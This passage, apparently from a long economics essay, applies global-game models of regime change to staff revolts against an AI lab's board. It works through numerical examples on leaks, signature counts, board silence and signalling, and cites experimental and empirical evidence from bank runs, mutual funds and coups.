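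Only staff with private signals between 0.50 and 0.76 switch from abstaining to joining the revolt. For example, an employee with a signal of 0.70 gave the revolt a 20 per cent chance of success before the report and gives it a 60 per cent chance afterwards, although their estimate of the decision's strength has hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. Staff with much higher signals still abstain.

The effect is this large only because α/√β is close to the limit. If the report were vaguer, with a precision of 2.5, the same fall in z would raise θ* only to about 0.51, a smaller rise than the private remarks cause. Whether a leak matters more than office gossip therefore depends on how informative staff think it is and how many of them see it.

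### When expectations decide the outcome

If the report is as accurate as each employee's own information, α is also 25 and α/√β is 5, twice the limit. With z at 0.50, the equation then has three solutions for θ*: about 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99.

The middle solution is unstable. If staff expect a revolt to topple slightly stronger decisions than that, their reactions push θ* further up, and if they expect slightly less of it, their reactions push θ* further down. The outer two solutions are stable. At the lowest, almost every decision stands, including one that a twentieth of the staff could overturn, while at the highest, almost every decision falls. Eliminating bad choices round by round earlier left a single strategy, but now it determines only what happens below the lowest solution and above the highest. Between them, whether a decision stands depends almost entirely on what staff expect.

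The strength given in the report, z, still matters. With these precisions, there are three equilibria only if z is between about 0.36 and 0.64. At 0.30, the only equilibrium is one in which nearly every decision falls, and at 0.70 it is one in which nearly every decision stands.

If reports have independent errors, their precisions add up, so two reports of precision 10 together have a precision of 20, well above the limit of 12.5. A lab may thus have one equilibrium after a single careful story and several after a week of good reporting. Ten outlets repeating the same leak would reach more people but add no evidence. Better private information has the opposite effect. If α is 25, raising β to about 100 would halve the typical private error to 0.1 and restore a single equilibrium.

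### Resolve, actions and job offers

The model treats news differently depending on what it reveals.

| What the news is about | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The board's resolve | Leaked minutes show two directors wavering | z, and so everyone's view of θ |
| Other people's actions | A running count of signatures | Expected turnout, and often views of θ |
| The outside option (what an employee gets by leaving) | A rival offers jobs to all who leave | The cost ratio, c |

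One article can do all three. In November 2023, the Irish Times reported that OpenAI's board was standing firm, gave the number of signatures, and named the company that staff were threatening to join.

News about the outside option can strengthen a revolt even though it reveals nothing about the board. In the earlier example, with α at 10, β at 25 and z at 0.50, a job offer might lower the cost ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. If each employee hears of the offer privately and assumes that nobody else has, the revolt can overturn decisions with a strength of up to θ* = 0.54. If the offer is common knowledge, θ* rises to 0.83. Without a public signal about the board, the same commonly known offer would raise θ* only to 0.60. A precise shared view of the board therefore makes staff more sensitive to a job offer, because each can better predict how the others will respond to it.

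### Watching the signatures

Staff create some public signals themselves. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning study similar signals in financial markets, where prices reveal some of what traders privately know, and in crowds whose members watch one another. They find that the public signal becomes more precise when private information does.

Making private signals more accurate also makes a signature count more informative, so it no longer guarantees a single equilibrium. Suppose that everyone with a private signal below 0.5 signs. If β is 25, the share who sign is 60 per cent when the decision's strength is 0.45 and 40 per cent when it is 0.55. If β is 400, the shares are 84 and 16 per cent. Staff could barely distinguish the first two cases from a rough count, but could easily distinguish the second two. In Angeletos and Werning's main model, multiple equilibria are certain to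 exist once the errors are small enough.

The count need not be public. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021), each person gets a private estimate of how far turnout exceeds what the revolt needs. Several equilibria exist if the typical error in that estimate is below about 0.4, or 40 percentage points of turnout. An employee who has asked around among a few teams might have an estimate that accurate.

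Grafenhofer and Kuhle's result concerns crowds that people can still leave, such as a queue outside a bank that hasn't opened or investors who have signed non-binding letters of intent. If people instead observe early movers who cannot reverse their decisions, they mainly learn about the state of affairs, and accurate private information again leads to a single equilibrium. A circulating letter whose signatories say they "may" resign is closer to the queue, while a series of actual resignations is closer to the early movers. By this reasoning, expectations alone are more likely to decide the outcome of a letter than of a wave of resignations. The comparison is imperfect because withdrawing one's name from a letter is more awkward than leaving a queue.

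A signal that players create does not always restore multiple equilibria. *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates* (Tarashev, 2003) models speculators whose trades set the interest rate they all observe. A higher rate makes the currency peg more costly to keep but also attracts money that helps defend it. Because these effects partly cancel out, speculators who watch the rate remain unsure what will happen, and the model can still have a single equilibrium. A growing signature count has no obvious offsetting effect, unless it prompts investors or other staff to rally behind the board.

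### After a failed revolt

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models people who can attack repeatedly and learn between attempts. If a first staff revolt against a decision fails, everyone knows that the decision's strength, θ, is above the first critical level, so nobody has reason to join another revolt unless others do. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which staff never try again, and it is the only one if they learn nothing more.

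If staff keep learning about the board, a second revolt can become possible. Suppose early coverage portrays the board as strong, with z at 0.60 and α at 10. β is again 25 and the cost ratio is 0.5. The first revolt brings down only decisions weaker than 0.23, so one with a strength of 0.40 survives. Over the following months, staff privately learn much more about the board, and their typical error falls from 0.2 to 0.05. They now rely less on the early coverage, and an equilibrium appears in which a second revolt brings down decisions with a strength of up to about 0.47. That would include the decision at 0.40, though staff might still never attempt a second revolt. A decision stronger than 0.5 would survive every attempt.

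Angeletos and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as periods of tranquillity, when no attack is possible, alternating with periods of distress, when an attack is possible but may not happen. So the decision's strength can determine whether it eventually survives without determining when or how often staff revolt. A quiet period can last longer if staff stand to lose more by joining a revolt, but the loss needed to deter them may grow as they learn more.

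Bad enough public news can end a quiet period at once. After a failed revolt, it takes worse news to do this than it did before. If staff can also see how many people joined the failed attempt, a near miss may encourage another immediately, because it suggests that the decision only just survived. Signatures on a failed letter would usually show how many joined. Angeletos and colleagues' main model leaves out other consequences of a failed revolt that could matter in a lab, such as the board dismissing the organisers or disappointed staff resigning one by one.

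### News that reveals nothing

Staff might also coordinate on an irrelevant cue, which economists call a sunspot, such as a strange mood at a company meeting. If everyone observes the cue perfectly and expects the others to act on it, it makes sense for each person to do the same, but the theory provides no way to estimate how likely a revolt is.

Mitkov (2025), in *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, shows that slightly blurred observation can lead to a single equilibrium. The model adds a defender who prepares in secret, cannot commit to a plan and prepares more when an attack seems likelier. Players know the strength of the status quo, so the single equilibrium arises for a different reason than in a global game.

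In an example based on Mitkov's form of payoffs, a revolt needs 60 per cent of staff, and joining costs each person $4,000. The board can quietly reduce what joiners would gain if the revolt succeeded, for instance by limiting a reinstated executive's power to promote supporters. If the board thinks a revolt is impossible, it does nothing, and joiners would gain $13,000. For each 10 percentage points it adds to its estimate of the probability of a revolt, its preparations reduce this gain by $1,000.

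If everyone sees the cue perfectly, the probability of a revolt can be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the gain has fallen to $4,000, which only just covers the cost of joining. If each person instead sees the cue with a tiny private error, someone on the verge of switching between joining and abstaining thinks every turnout is equally likely and so gives the revolt a 40 per cent chance of success. That person is indifferent only if the gain is $10,000, which requires a 30 per cent probability of revolt. Staff could also ignore the cue, in which case nobody revolts.

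Unlike θ*, this probability changes smoothly, so a slightly better job market makes a revolt only slightly more likely. The result depends on the board's preparations staying hidden, so it would not apply if the board announced them convincingly.

Hidden defence can instead produce three equilibria in a global game that has no public signal. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) models this with a large investor who may secretly pay to defend a currency, but does so only when the defence could make a difference. In the paper's numerical example, however, an undefended currency falls only if its strength is below 0.09 in every equilibrium, so which equilibrium occurs matters for only a small range of currencies.

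### When a leak calms staff

A leak can protect the board's decision if it shows that the board is more united than people thought. In the example with α at 10 and β at 25, raising z from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers θ* from 0.50 to about 0.33. A public count can also help the board if the list of names stops growing well short of what the revolt needs. News that a rival has only a few jobs to offer can help the board too.

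A new report can be more favourable to the board than earlier coverage and still raise θ*. Suppose that early coverage has a precision of 5 and puts the decision's strength at 0.40. With β at 25 and a cost ratio of 0.5, θ* is 0.57. If a second, independent report of the same precision puts the strength at 0.50, θ* rises to 0.67. Staff already expected a revolt to topple any decision weaker than 0.57, and the new report makes them more confident that this one is weak enough. If the second report had put the strength at 0.65, θ* would have fallen to 0.41. With a cost ratio of 0.5, a new report lowers θ* only if it puts the decision's strength above the current θ*.

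More accurate private information can also make staff less likely to revolt, depending on the public mood. Heinemann and Illing found that a more transparent government policy makes currency attacks less likely when the errors in people's signals are uniformly distributed. With normally distributed errors and a public signal, the effect can go either way. If z is 0.45 and α is 10, raising β from 25 to 100 lowers θ* from 0.67 to 0.53, because staff rely less on the gloomy coverage. But if z is 0.55, the same change raises θ* from 0.33 to 0.47. Staff who get to know their directors better are then more likely to revolt, because they rely less on the favourable coverage that had discouraged them.

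## What changes when a large employer, an organiser or the board itself speaks?

In the models so far, news about the board arrives by chance, and no single participant can affect the outcome. A real revolt at a lab may also involve senior researchers the company would struggle to replace, organisers who circulate a letter, and directors who choose how much to explain. Staff know that all of these people have a stake in what staff conclude.

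### A group that acts as one

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds a single large speculator to the currency-attack model. It controls a share λ of the money that could be used against the currency, has its own private signal, and profits if the currency falls. The other speculators are tiny, and everyone chooses at the same time. The game still has only one equilibrium.

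In a lab, the closest equivalent is a group of senior researchers who have agreed to act together. Suppose losing them would hurt the lab as much as losing 20 per cent of its staff (λ = 0.2), the cost ratio c is 0.4, and everyone's private signals are very accurate. Without such a group, θ* would be 0.60. If the group is much better informed than everyone else, θ* rises to 1 − c + λc, or 0.68. It rises because other staff can rely on the group to join whenever the revolt can succeed, so they play the original game among the remaining 80 per cent. Sixty per cent of 80 is 48, and adding the group's 20 gives 68 per cent.

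If the group is much worse informed than other staff, those staff cannot count on it to join them, and θ* stays at 0.60. Such a group makes a difference only if its share exceeds the cost ratio, here 40 per cent. These results hold when signals are very accurate. With less accurate signals, Corsetti and colleagues could not show that a large player always makes collapse more likely, though in their simulations it did make small players more aggressive.

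### Moving first, in full view

In a second version of the model, players can act early or late, and those who act late can see what the early movers did. Small players wait because they would influence nobody by acting early and may learn something by waiting. The large player moves first to influence the rest. With λ at 0.2 and c at 0.4, the critical strength depends on what the senior group does and how well informed it is.

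| | Group acts unseen | Group visibly joins | Group visibly stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better informed than other staff | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Much worse informed than other staff | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

When a group is much better informed than other staff, the others ignore their own signals and copy it, so the group's size no longer matters. If everyone believes that five researchers know the directors' real position, those five could start a revolt as effectively as fifty could, or stop one by visibly staying out. The board would then gain more by persuading those five than by addressing the whole company.

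In the model, a player who has attacked cannot withdraw and loses money if the attack fails. The model therefore fits a resignation better than a signature on a cautious letter, which reveals less about how likely the signatory thinks success is.

Evidence from currency markets was mixed when Corsetti and colleagues wrote. A 1998 International Monetary Fund study concluded that hedge funds moved later than other investors in the Asian crisis, while a later international study group could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role.

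### Investors and rival employers

A large player who would lose from a collapse can have the opposite effect. Corsetti and colleagues give the example of a pension fund that owns shares in a country whose currency is under attack. The fund would prefer the currency to hold, but it will sell if it thinks an attack is likely enough to succeed.

A lab's lead investor may gain if the board backs down but will lose if the staff leave, so it might encourage staff to sign a letter while discouraging them from resigning. If it can also withhold money or computing power, it adds to the pressure on the board much as a group of senior researchers would.

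A rival employer adds nothing to the turnout, but its job offers lower the cost ratio. The offers are weak evidence about the board's strength, because the rival benefits from hiring the researchers even if the board never gives way. They are stronger evidence if the employer is also a major investor with access to the directors, as Microsoft was in 2023. An employer may also have reasons to keep quiet, just as speculators like to build up their positions before prices move against them. A company that wants a few researchers cheaply would do better to approach them privately. A public offer makes more sense if it wants the whole team.

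### What an organiser's effort reveals

Organisers may control no bloc of staff and know no more about the board than anyone else. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a revolutionary vanguard in this position can still influence a revolt by carrying out attacks that everyone sees. Each citizen knows how much they dislike the government, but not how much others do. The scale of the violence depends on the vanguard's effort and on luck, but also on public discontent, because the vanguard relies on the population for recruits and shelter. When citizens see more violence than they expected, they conclude that discontent is widespread and that a revolution is more likely to succeed.

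Bueno de Mesquita notes that any public action could play this role if its scale grows with both effort and discontent. A staff letter meets this condition. Suppose staff expect the organisers to collect 150 names by evening. If 250 people sign, everyone learns that the board's decision is less popular than they thought. If only 80 sign, the letter helps the board. Staff allow for how hard they think the organisers are working, and in equilibrium they judge this correctly, so extra effort doesn't mislead them on average. The organisers must still work hard, because staff would interpret a short list as a lack of support.

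A long list matters most to people with mild objections. Suppose that joining costs $4,000, and that people get half the value of a successful revolt only if they joined it. Someone who values success at $20,000 will join if they think the revolt has at least a 40 per cent chance. Someone who values it at $12,000 needs a 67 per cent chance. If a surprisingly long list raises everyone's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, the second person joins too, even though they dislike the decision no more than before.

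Colleagues learn much more from the signature of a director's longstanding ally than from that of a known critic of the board. Similarly, in a 1994 model by Susanne Lohmann, which Bueno de Mesquita discusses, extremists reveal nothing by protesting because they would protest whatever they knew.

Nobody in this model is discontented enough to join alone, so it is not a global game and always has an equilibrium in which nobody joins, however unpopular the government is. Bueno de Mesquita also assumes that the vanguard cannot move people from that equilibrium to one in which they take part, so vanguards put in effort only where people are already prepared to act if success looks likely. A revolt that follows an energetic campaign at a lab is therefore weak evidence that the campaign caused it, since the same staff might have revolted without it.

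### Messages that staff only partly believe

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a government that knows its own strength and can spend resources to appear stronger. Citizens learn about that strength from media outlets that balance accuracy against pleasing the government. If the government exaggerates its strength by a, and the outlets have reliability r, their reports overstate it by (1 − r)a on average. For example, an exaggeration of 0.2 with a reliability of 0.75 inflates reports by 0.05.

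Citizens know that governments exaggerate, and they allow for it. But governments of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, so citizens cannot tell exactly how much to discount. If citizens could pool everything they knew and act as one, the exaggeration would fail.

The model has a single equilibrium, in which more information can help the government. More reports make each citizen's information more precise, so opinions cluster tightly around the inflated average. A small exaggeration can then dissuade many people who would otherwise have joined a revolt. If there are enough reports, the government survives whenever survival is possible. Under those conditions, more reliable outlets hurt the government, and a given percentage rise in reliability matters exactly twice as much as the same percentage rise in the quantity of information. An earlier draft under the same title,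 Edmond (2007), found that propaganda could work even if citizens also had good private information that the government hadn't manipulated.

A board might therefore protect its decision by having every manager repeat its account, even to sceptical staff. Independent reporters would make this harder. Exaggeration is also less likely to work on a few hundred colleagues who share a messaging system, because they can compare what they were told far more easily than the citizens of a dictatorship can.

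Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, let an opposition leader answer the government. Both know the government's true strength and can spend effort to shift what citizens believe, and citizens take what they hear at face value. Some citizens are partisans who always attack, but neither side knows how many when it speaks. If the government is very strong or very weak, neither side speaks. If it is on the brink of collapse, only the opposition speaks. The opposition puts in more effort when it has more to gain relative to the burden of speaking, when citizens' private signals are more precise and when attacking demands less of citizens.

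By this reasoning, a silent board facing a loud campaign is probably close to losing. But the government in the model stays silent because it would gain almost nothing by barely surviving. A board that thought its decision would prevent serious harm would value even a narrow victory, so it might speak. Staff at a lab are also unlikely to take both sides' statements at face value.

Partisans who would join any revolt make other staff more willing to join, even if neither side says anything, because the others can count on them to take part. If these partisans are 10 per cent of staff and the cost ratio is 0.4 for everyone else, θ* rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

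### A defence that costs the board something

Besides making statements, a board can defend its decision at some expense to itself, for example by committing scarce money to retention bonuses that staff lose if they join a revolt. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies what people infer from such a defence. The defender learns its own strength and then decides whether to give up some of its payoff to make attacking less attractive. Each potential attacker sees what the defender did, receives a private signal of its strength and chooses whether to attack. If the status quo survives, the defender gains its strength minus the size of the attack, and otherwise it gains nothing.

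A board whose decision has a strength of 0.2 would not give up 0.3 to defend it, even if the defence stopped the revolt completely. If staff see a board give up 0.3, they can infer that the decision's strength is at least 0.3. A decision that strong will stand if nobody joins the revolt, so everyone can safely stay out if they expect the others to. Very strong boards don't defend their decisions, because few people would join a revolt against them anyway, so only boards of middling strength do.

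This works only if staff interpret the payment that way. In another equilibrium, they ignore it, so no board pays. The formulas in Angeletos and colleagues' paper give the following results for a cost ratio of 0.4 before any defence and private signals with a typical error of 0.1.

| Defence that staff find convincing | Strength of decisions that boards defend | Decision falls if its strength is below |
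|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 |
| One that costs the board 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.50 |
| One that costs the board 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 0.30 |
| One that costs the board 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.38 | 0.10 |

The board would prefer the last row, but which row applies depends on what staff expect. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap. If only a defence costing 0.5 would convince staff, a board that spends 0.3 wastes it. In another equilibrium, any unexpected defence makes staff more willing to revolt.

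The model without signalling had a single equilibrium, so the multiple equilibria come from what the defence reveals. They can survive even if each person sees the defence with a private error, and even if the defence discourages joining only through the loss the board accepts to make it. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the analysis, predicts that, whichever equilibrium occurs, defenders accept this loss only when their strength is moderate, and that the range in which they do so shrinks as people's information improves. With a typical error of 0.02 instead of 0.1, boards would accept a loss of 0.3 only to defend decisions with strengths between 0.30 and 0.33.

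These results assume that a stronger decision is worth more to the board. If boards with few loyal staff care most about their decisions, the weakest boards that could still survive may be the ones that defend their decisions, and staff would be right to see a defence as a sign of weakness.

### Why silence is ambiguous

If only middling boards defend themselves, a board that does nothing is either very strong or very weak, and staff have to use their private signals to judge which. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* examines who benefits when people expect a defence that requires a greater sacrifice from the board. Boards that defend themselves are worse off because they give up more. Strong boards that do nothing can gain, because more of the quiet boards are then strong, which may make staff less inclined to revolt when they see no defence.

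However, a strong board gains from a high standard of proof only if staff's private signals are inaccurate enough. The errors in this model are uniformly distributed, and the largest possible error must exceed (1 − c)/2c, where c is the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 0.4, the largest error must exceed 0.75 on a scale where most decisions lie between 0 and 1, so staff would need to know almost nothing about their board. With a cost ratio of 0.8, it must exceed only 0.125. A strong board is therefore more likely to benefit from a high standard of proof when joining a revolt is already risky.

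### Defending in secret

A board may try to avoid revealing anything by defending its decision quietly, for instance with private pay offers to important staff. According to Lukyanov and Yosifov's summary, Jann and Schottmüller's *Regime Change Games with an Active Defender* (2021) models a defender who secretly chooses how much to invest against a finite number of attackers. The model has a unique equilibrium if there are enough potential attackers.

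In Lukyanov and Yosifov's own model, where the defender can only defend or not, the three equilibria mentioned earlier exist only at some costs of defence. If defence costs too much, the defender never defends and the usual single equilibrium remains. At an intermediate cost, attackers may expect a lot of protection and hold back, or expect less and attack more readily, and either expectation can be correct. In the third equilibrium, the defender never defends.

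The numbers in their example are far from those of a typical lab revolt. Attackers join only if they are at least 92 per cent sure of success, and the defender can cancel out an attack that 80 per cent of them join. The example therefore doesn't show how often secret defence would have this effect at a lab.

### Should the board explain itself?

A board may have good reasons to stay silent. Directors who publicly accuse an executive of misconduct risk being sued, and their statements may be used against the company in other lawsuits. If their evidence came from a few employees, even a vague account could identify those employees. Future sources would then be less likely to come forward, which would weaken the board's oversight long after the revolt ended.

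If the board stays silent, staff may conclude that it has no good explanation or is divided. How reasonable that conclusion is depends on how often strong boards also stay silent. Suppose staff think their board is equally likely to be strong or weak, and 90 per cent of weak boards would say nothing. If only 10 per cent of strong boards would say nothing, silence makes staff 90 per cent sure that theirs is weak. That falls to 64 per cent if lawyers would keep half of strong boards quiet. If lawyers would keep 90 per cent of strong boards quiet, staff learn nothing from silence. Silence is therefore more dangerous when staff expect an explanation, for example because the board promised one.

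The board's silence can act as a public signal because everyone can see it. As in the earlier press-report example, even a small fall in public confidence can then raise θ* sharply. If the board explains itself privately to each employee, it may change opinions without removing this effect, because employees still don't know what their colleagues have heard.

A board also takes risks by speaking. A weak board can say it is united as easily as a strong one, so staff have little reason to believe it. A detailed account that exposes the directors to a lawsuit is more convincing, partly because a board that expected to give way would be less willing to take that risk. The legal risk that gives a board a reason to stay silent may therefore make its explanation more credible. But if the account shows that the board's position is only moderately strong, it could make a revolt more likely, even if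 rumours had suggested the position was weaker.

A board can use these models to predict how staff will interpret its behaviour, but not to weigh that against the risk of a lawsuit or the safety of a source. The models also leave out much of what a good explanation might do. Staff who learn why the board acted may come to agree with it, and some may then be ashamed to join a revolt, regardless of how strong they think the board is.

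None of these models includes bargaining, but they suggest why a board might avoid negotiating in public. When a board opens talks publicly, everyone learns at once that it might give way. The terms it offers can also make joining more attractive. In the earlier lab example, where θ* is 0.6, the board might promise during the talks not to punish anyone who signed. If this halves what a person loses by joining, θ* rises to 0.8. Private talks with a few senior researchers avoid these effects unless somebody leaks them, and may be enough if the rest of the staff then see those researchers stay.

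## How well do these models predict real runs and attacks?

Economists have tested these models in computer-based experiments with students and against data on mutual funds, banks, and seventy years of coups. Several of the tests are relevant to how staff might behave, though none involved a staff revolt.

### Attacks in the laboratory

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) turned the currency-attack model into a game for groups of 15 students who could not talk to one another. The details here come from an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), which covers 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Players chose between a safe payoff (20 points in half of the rounds, 50 in the other half) and a risky prize of Y points, which the computer drew at random between 10 and 90. Those who took the risk won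 the prize only if enough others took it too, and a higher Y meant that fewer were needed. In the harder version, eight of the 15 had to take the risk when Y was 50, but only five when it was 60. A high Y corresponds to a weak currency, or to a board decision that is easy to overturn.

In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each player saw only a private signal that could be wrong by up to 10 points. Players nearly always behaved as the theory assumes, taking the safe payoff when the number they saw was below some cutoff and the risk when it was above. Among students new to the game, 92 per cent of strategies fitted a sensible cutoff. Players needed some practice to do this, and only about 11 of the 15 in a group did so in the first round.

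| Safe payoff | Players needed when Y is 50 | Predicted cutoff (private signals) | Observed cutoff (private signals) | Observed cutoff (Y public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the theory predicted behavior well when the safe payoff was 20. When it was 50, players attacked at much lower values of Y than predicted. Cutoffs still moved in the predicted direction, rising when players had more to give up by attacking and when an attack required more players to succeed.

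Attacks were easy to predict when everyone saw Y, even though the theory allows many outcomes in that case. Each group quickly settled on a cutoff, and in 24 of the 26 halves of these sessions a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones. Making Y public lowered the point at which attacks began to succeed by only 2.45, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. Heinemann and colleagues concluded that multiple equilibria are a poor reason to think public information destabilising. However, the experiment didn't test the large effect that the theory predicts when people receive a public report on top of private knowledge, as staff do when they read a newspaper story about their own board.

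Past success also affected behavior, though the standard model does not include it. Groups that began with a safe payoff of 50 learned to attack at values of Y only slightly above 50. When the safe payoff then fell to 20, they attacked at values about 5 points lower than groups that had started with 20. Staff who have already won a dispute with a board may likewise be more willing to join the next revolt.

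### When better information makes people bolder

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of the private signals. They put 202 New York University students into pairs for 50 rounds. Each student could stay out or pay 18 to join a project. A student who joined earned the project's value, which averaged 50, but over most of the range of values only if their partner also joined. A pair did best if both joined whenever the project was worth more than 18.

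| Typical error in the signal | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| None | No single prediction | 22.1 |

In theory, players with vague signals should rely on the high average value and join readily. As signals improve, they should become more cautious, because a player whose signal is near the cutoff can no longer tell whether the partner's is higher or lower. About 93 per cent of the students used cutoffs, but contrary to the theory, those with the most accurate signals joined most readily. They earned about 35 points a round, compared with the 24 they would have earned from equilibrium play.

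To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked another 58 of the students to estimate the project's value and how likely their partner was to join. Most judged the value fairly well, but they were too optimistic about their partners when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were vague. They seem to have let their certainty about the project's value affect how confident they were that their partner would join. If staff do the same, a detailed leak showing that a board is weak could embolden them more than the model predicts, and a vague rumour might embolden them less. Pairs coordinate more easily than large groups, though, so the experiment is a better guide to the direction of this effect in a lab than to its size.

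### Public signals and meaningless ones

The theory also predicts that people who want to match others will give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies. In a later experiment, reported in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, Szkup and Trevino (2025) gave people the same task with and without a partner whose choices mattered. Contrary to the theory, people relied too heavily on their private information when they had to anticipate someone else's choices, but not when they decided alone. Employees who behave like this would trust their own impressions of the directors more, and press coverage less, than the theory predicts.

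People sometimes coordinate on public signals that contain no information. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer gave players of a coordination game random signals unrelated to their payoffs. When a signal was public and easy to notice, players began to act on it, as sunspot theory allows. Highly correlated private signals sometimes had the same effect, even though acting on them was not an equilibrium. The stronger the correlation, the further the signals moved players from the cautious outcome. In an office, a story can reach everyone through dozens of separate conversations. The model treats these as private signals, but staff may respond to them much as they would to an announcement.

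These experiments make it plausible that publicity helps people coordinate, but they don't confirm the sharp jump the model predicts when a report is nearly precise enough to create several equilibria. A closer test would give each player a private signal, then publish a slightly worse report to the group, and compare how its members act with how people act in a group where each member received equally bad news in private.

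The predictions are also less reliable when players differ. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) gave players different payoffs. The shortcut described earlier, which assumes that every turnout is equally likely, predicted their choices better than the full theory did. Researchers, lawyers and office managers at a lab have very different job prospects elsewhere, so the shortcut may also predict their choices better.

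### Mutual funds and the problem of shared bad news

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to one another or to the same bad news. If half of a bank's depositors withdraw their money in a day, we can't tell from that number alone whether they feared that the others would withdraw or had read the accounts and concluded that the bank was insolvent.

Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, compared investors who had different reasons to worry about one another. An investor who leaves an American mutual fund receives that day's price for their shares. The fund often sells assets to cover that payment afterwards, so the remaining investors bear most of the cost of those sales. Using earlier estimates of trading costs, Chen and colleagues calculated that in a month when investors withdraw 20 per cent of a fund, those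 who stay lose about 0.37 per cent of their investment. The loss is larger if the fund holds assets that are hard to sell, such as shares in emerging markets, and smaller if it holds shares in large American companies.

If investors fear one another's withdrawals, bad performance should drive more of them out of funds whose assets are hard to sell than out of funds whose assets are easy to sell. Data on American stock funds from 1995 to 2005 showed this pattern, except in funds owned mostly by large investors, who have less to fear from others because they control so much of the fund themselves.

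Two other explanations could account for the same pattern. Bad performance might last longer in funds with hard-to-sell assets, which would be a good reason to leave whatever others did. Chen and colleagues looked at periods without very large withdrawals, and at closed-end funds, from which investors cannot withdraw, and found no sign of this. Alternatively, these funds might attract investors who follow the market more closely. But large institutions reacted more strongly to bad performance in funds with hard-to-sell assets when the other investors were mostly small, and not when they were mostly institutions. This difference is hard to explain unless the institutions had some concern about what the other investors would do.

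In 2017, Goldstein, Jiang and Ng found a similar pattern in corporate bond funds, where withdrawals responded more to bad performance when a fund's assets were harder to sell. Neither study shows that expectations alone can bring down a healthy institution. Most of the share-fund data come from calm periods, and the investors were responding to real losses. Their worry that others would withdraw amplified those losses.

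The finding about large investors fits the earlier contrast between large players who gain from a collapse and those who lose from it. Senior researchers at a lab could be in either position. They may be the last to join a revolt if they own a lot of equity and expect it to damage the company, but they may lead it if they have a secure offer from a rival and want the decision reversed.

### Twitter and Silicon Valley Bank

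Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender used by many technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). The bank was already vulnerable because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its assets and many of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover. Its depositors were also more like a lab's staff than most banks' customers are, because many of them belonged to one close community and followed the same people online.

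In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) examined whether Twitter made the crisis worse across American banks. People tweet more about a bank when it is in trouble, so to avoid confusing cause and effect, they measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run began. In the 2025 revision, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks. Exposure combined with the usual risk factors for a run also predicted larger withdrawals over the quarter.

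The June 2023 version uses 5.4 million tweets posted since January 2020, and the results were nearly the same when exposure was measured as far back as October 2022. A burst of tweets about a bank predicted falls in its share price over the following hours, especially if the bank had large unrealised losses and many uninsured deposits. Among these riskier banks, those that people tweeted about most lost about 30 per cent of their value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little Twitter activity lost about 15 per cent.

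The two versions differ on the role of tone. In 2023, Cookson and colleagues reported that more negative tweets led to larger immediate losses. In the revision, they found that attention amplified the risk of a run, particularly when many people retweeted a message, but negative sentiment did not. One would expect this if the tweets acted as public signals, but retweets also spread facts. A depositor who learned of the bank's losses from a retweet might have withdrawn without considering what other depositors would do. Cookson and colleagues accept that social media could work either by coordinating depositors or by informing them.

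Share prices are also an indirect measure of withdrawals, because shareholders may sell when they merely expect a run. Payment records, which Marco Cipriani and colleagues used in 2024 to identify bank runs, measure withdrawals more directly. The tone of tweets may still be a useful warning. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026), which analyses 160,000 tweets, reports that sentiment about both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank became significantly more negative before their runs. This doesn't show that the tweets caused the runs, because the change in sentiment could reflect the same bad news that frightened depositors.

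### Seventy years of coups

Coups resemble staff revolts more than bank runs do, because participants want to overturn somebody's authority. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, published in July 2026, fits a global game to records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. The data contain 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), of which 839 had a coup attempt and 376 of those had a successful coup.

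In the model's first stage, people attempt a coup if the expected benefit of taking part, b, is above zero. In the second, the attempt succeeds if the government's strength is below a critical level. When people's private signals are very accurate and a failed attempt costs each participant 1, that level is b/(1 + b), which is the earlier formula θ* = 1 − c in other symbols. The paper estimates how income, growth, democracy and other conditions affect the benefit of a coup and the strength of the government.

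The simplest version of the model implies that about 45 per cent of attempts succeed, which matches the data. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the model's constants were fitted to that data. The link between turnout and success is more informative.

| Type of attempt | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
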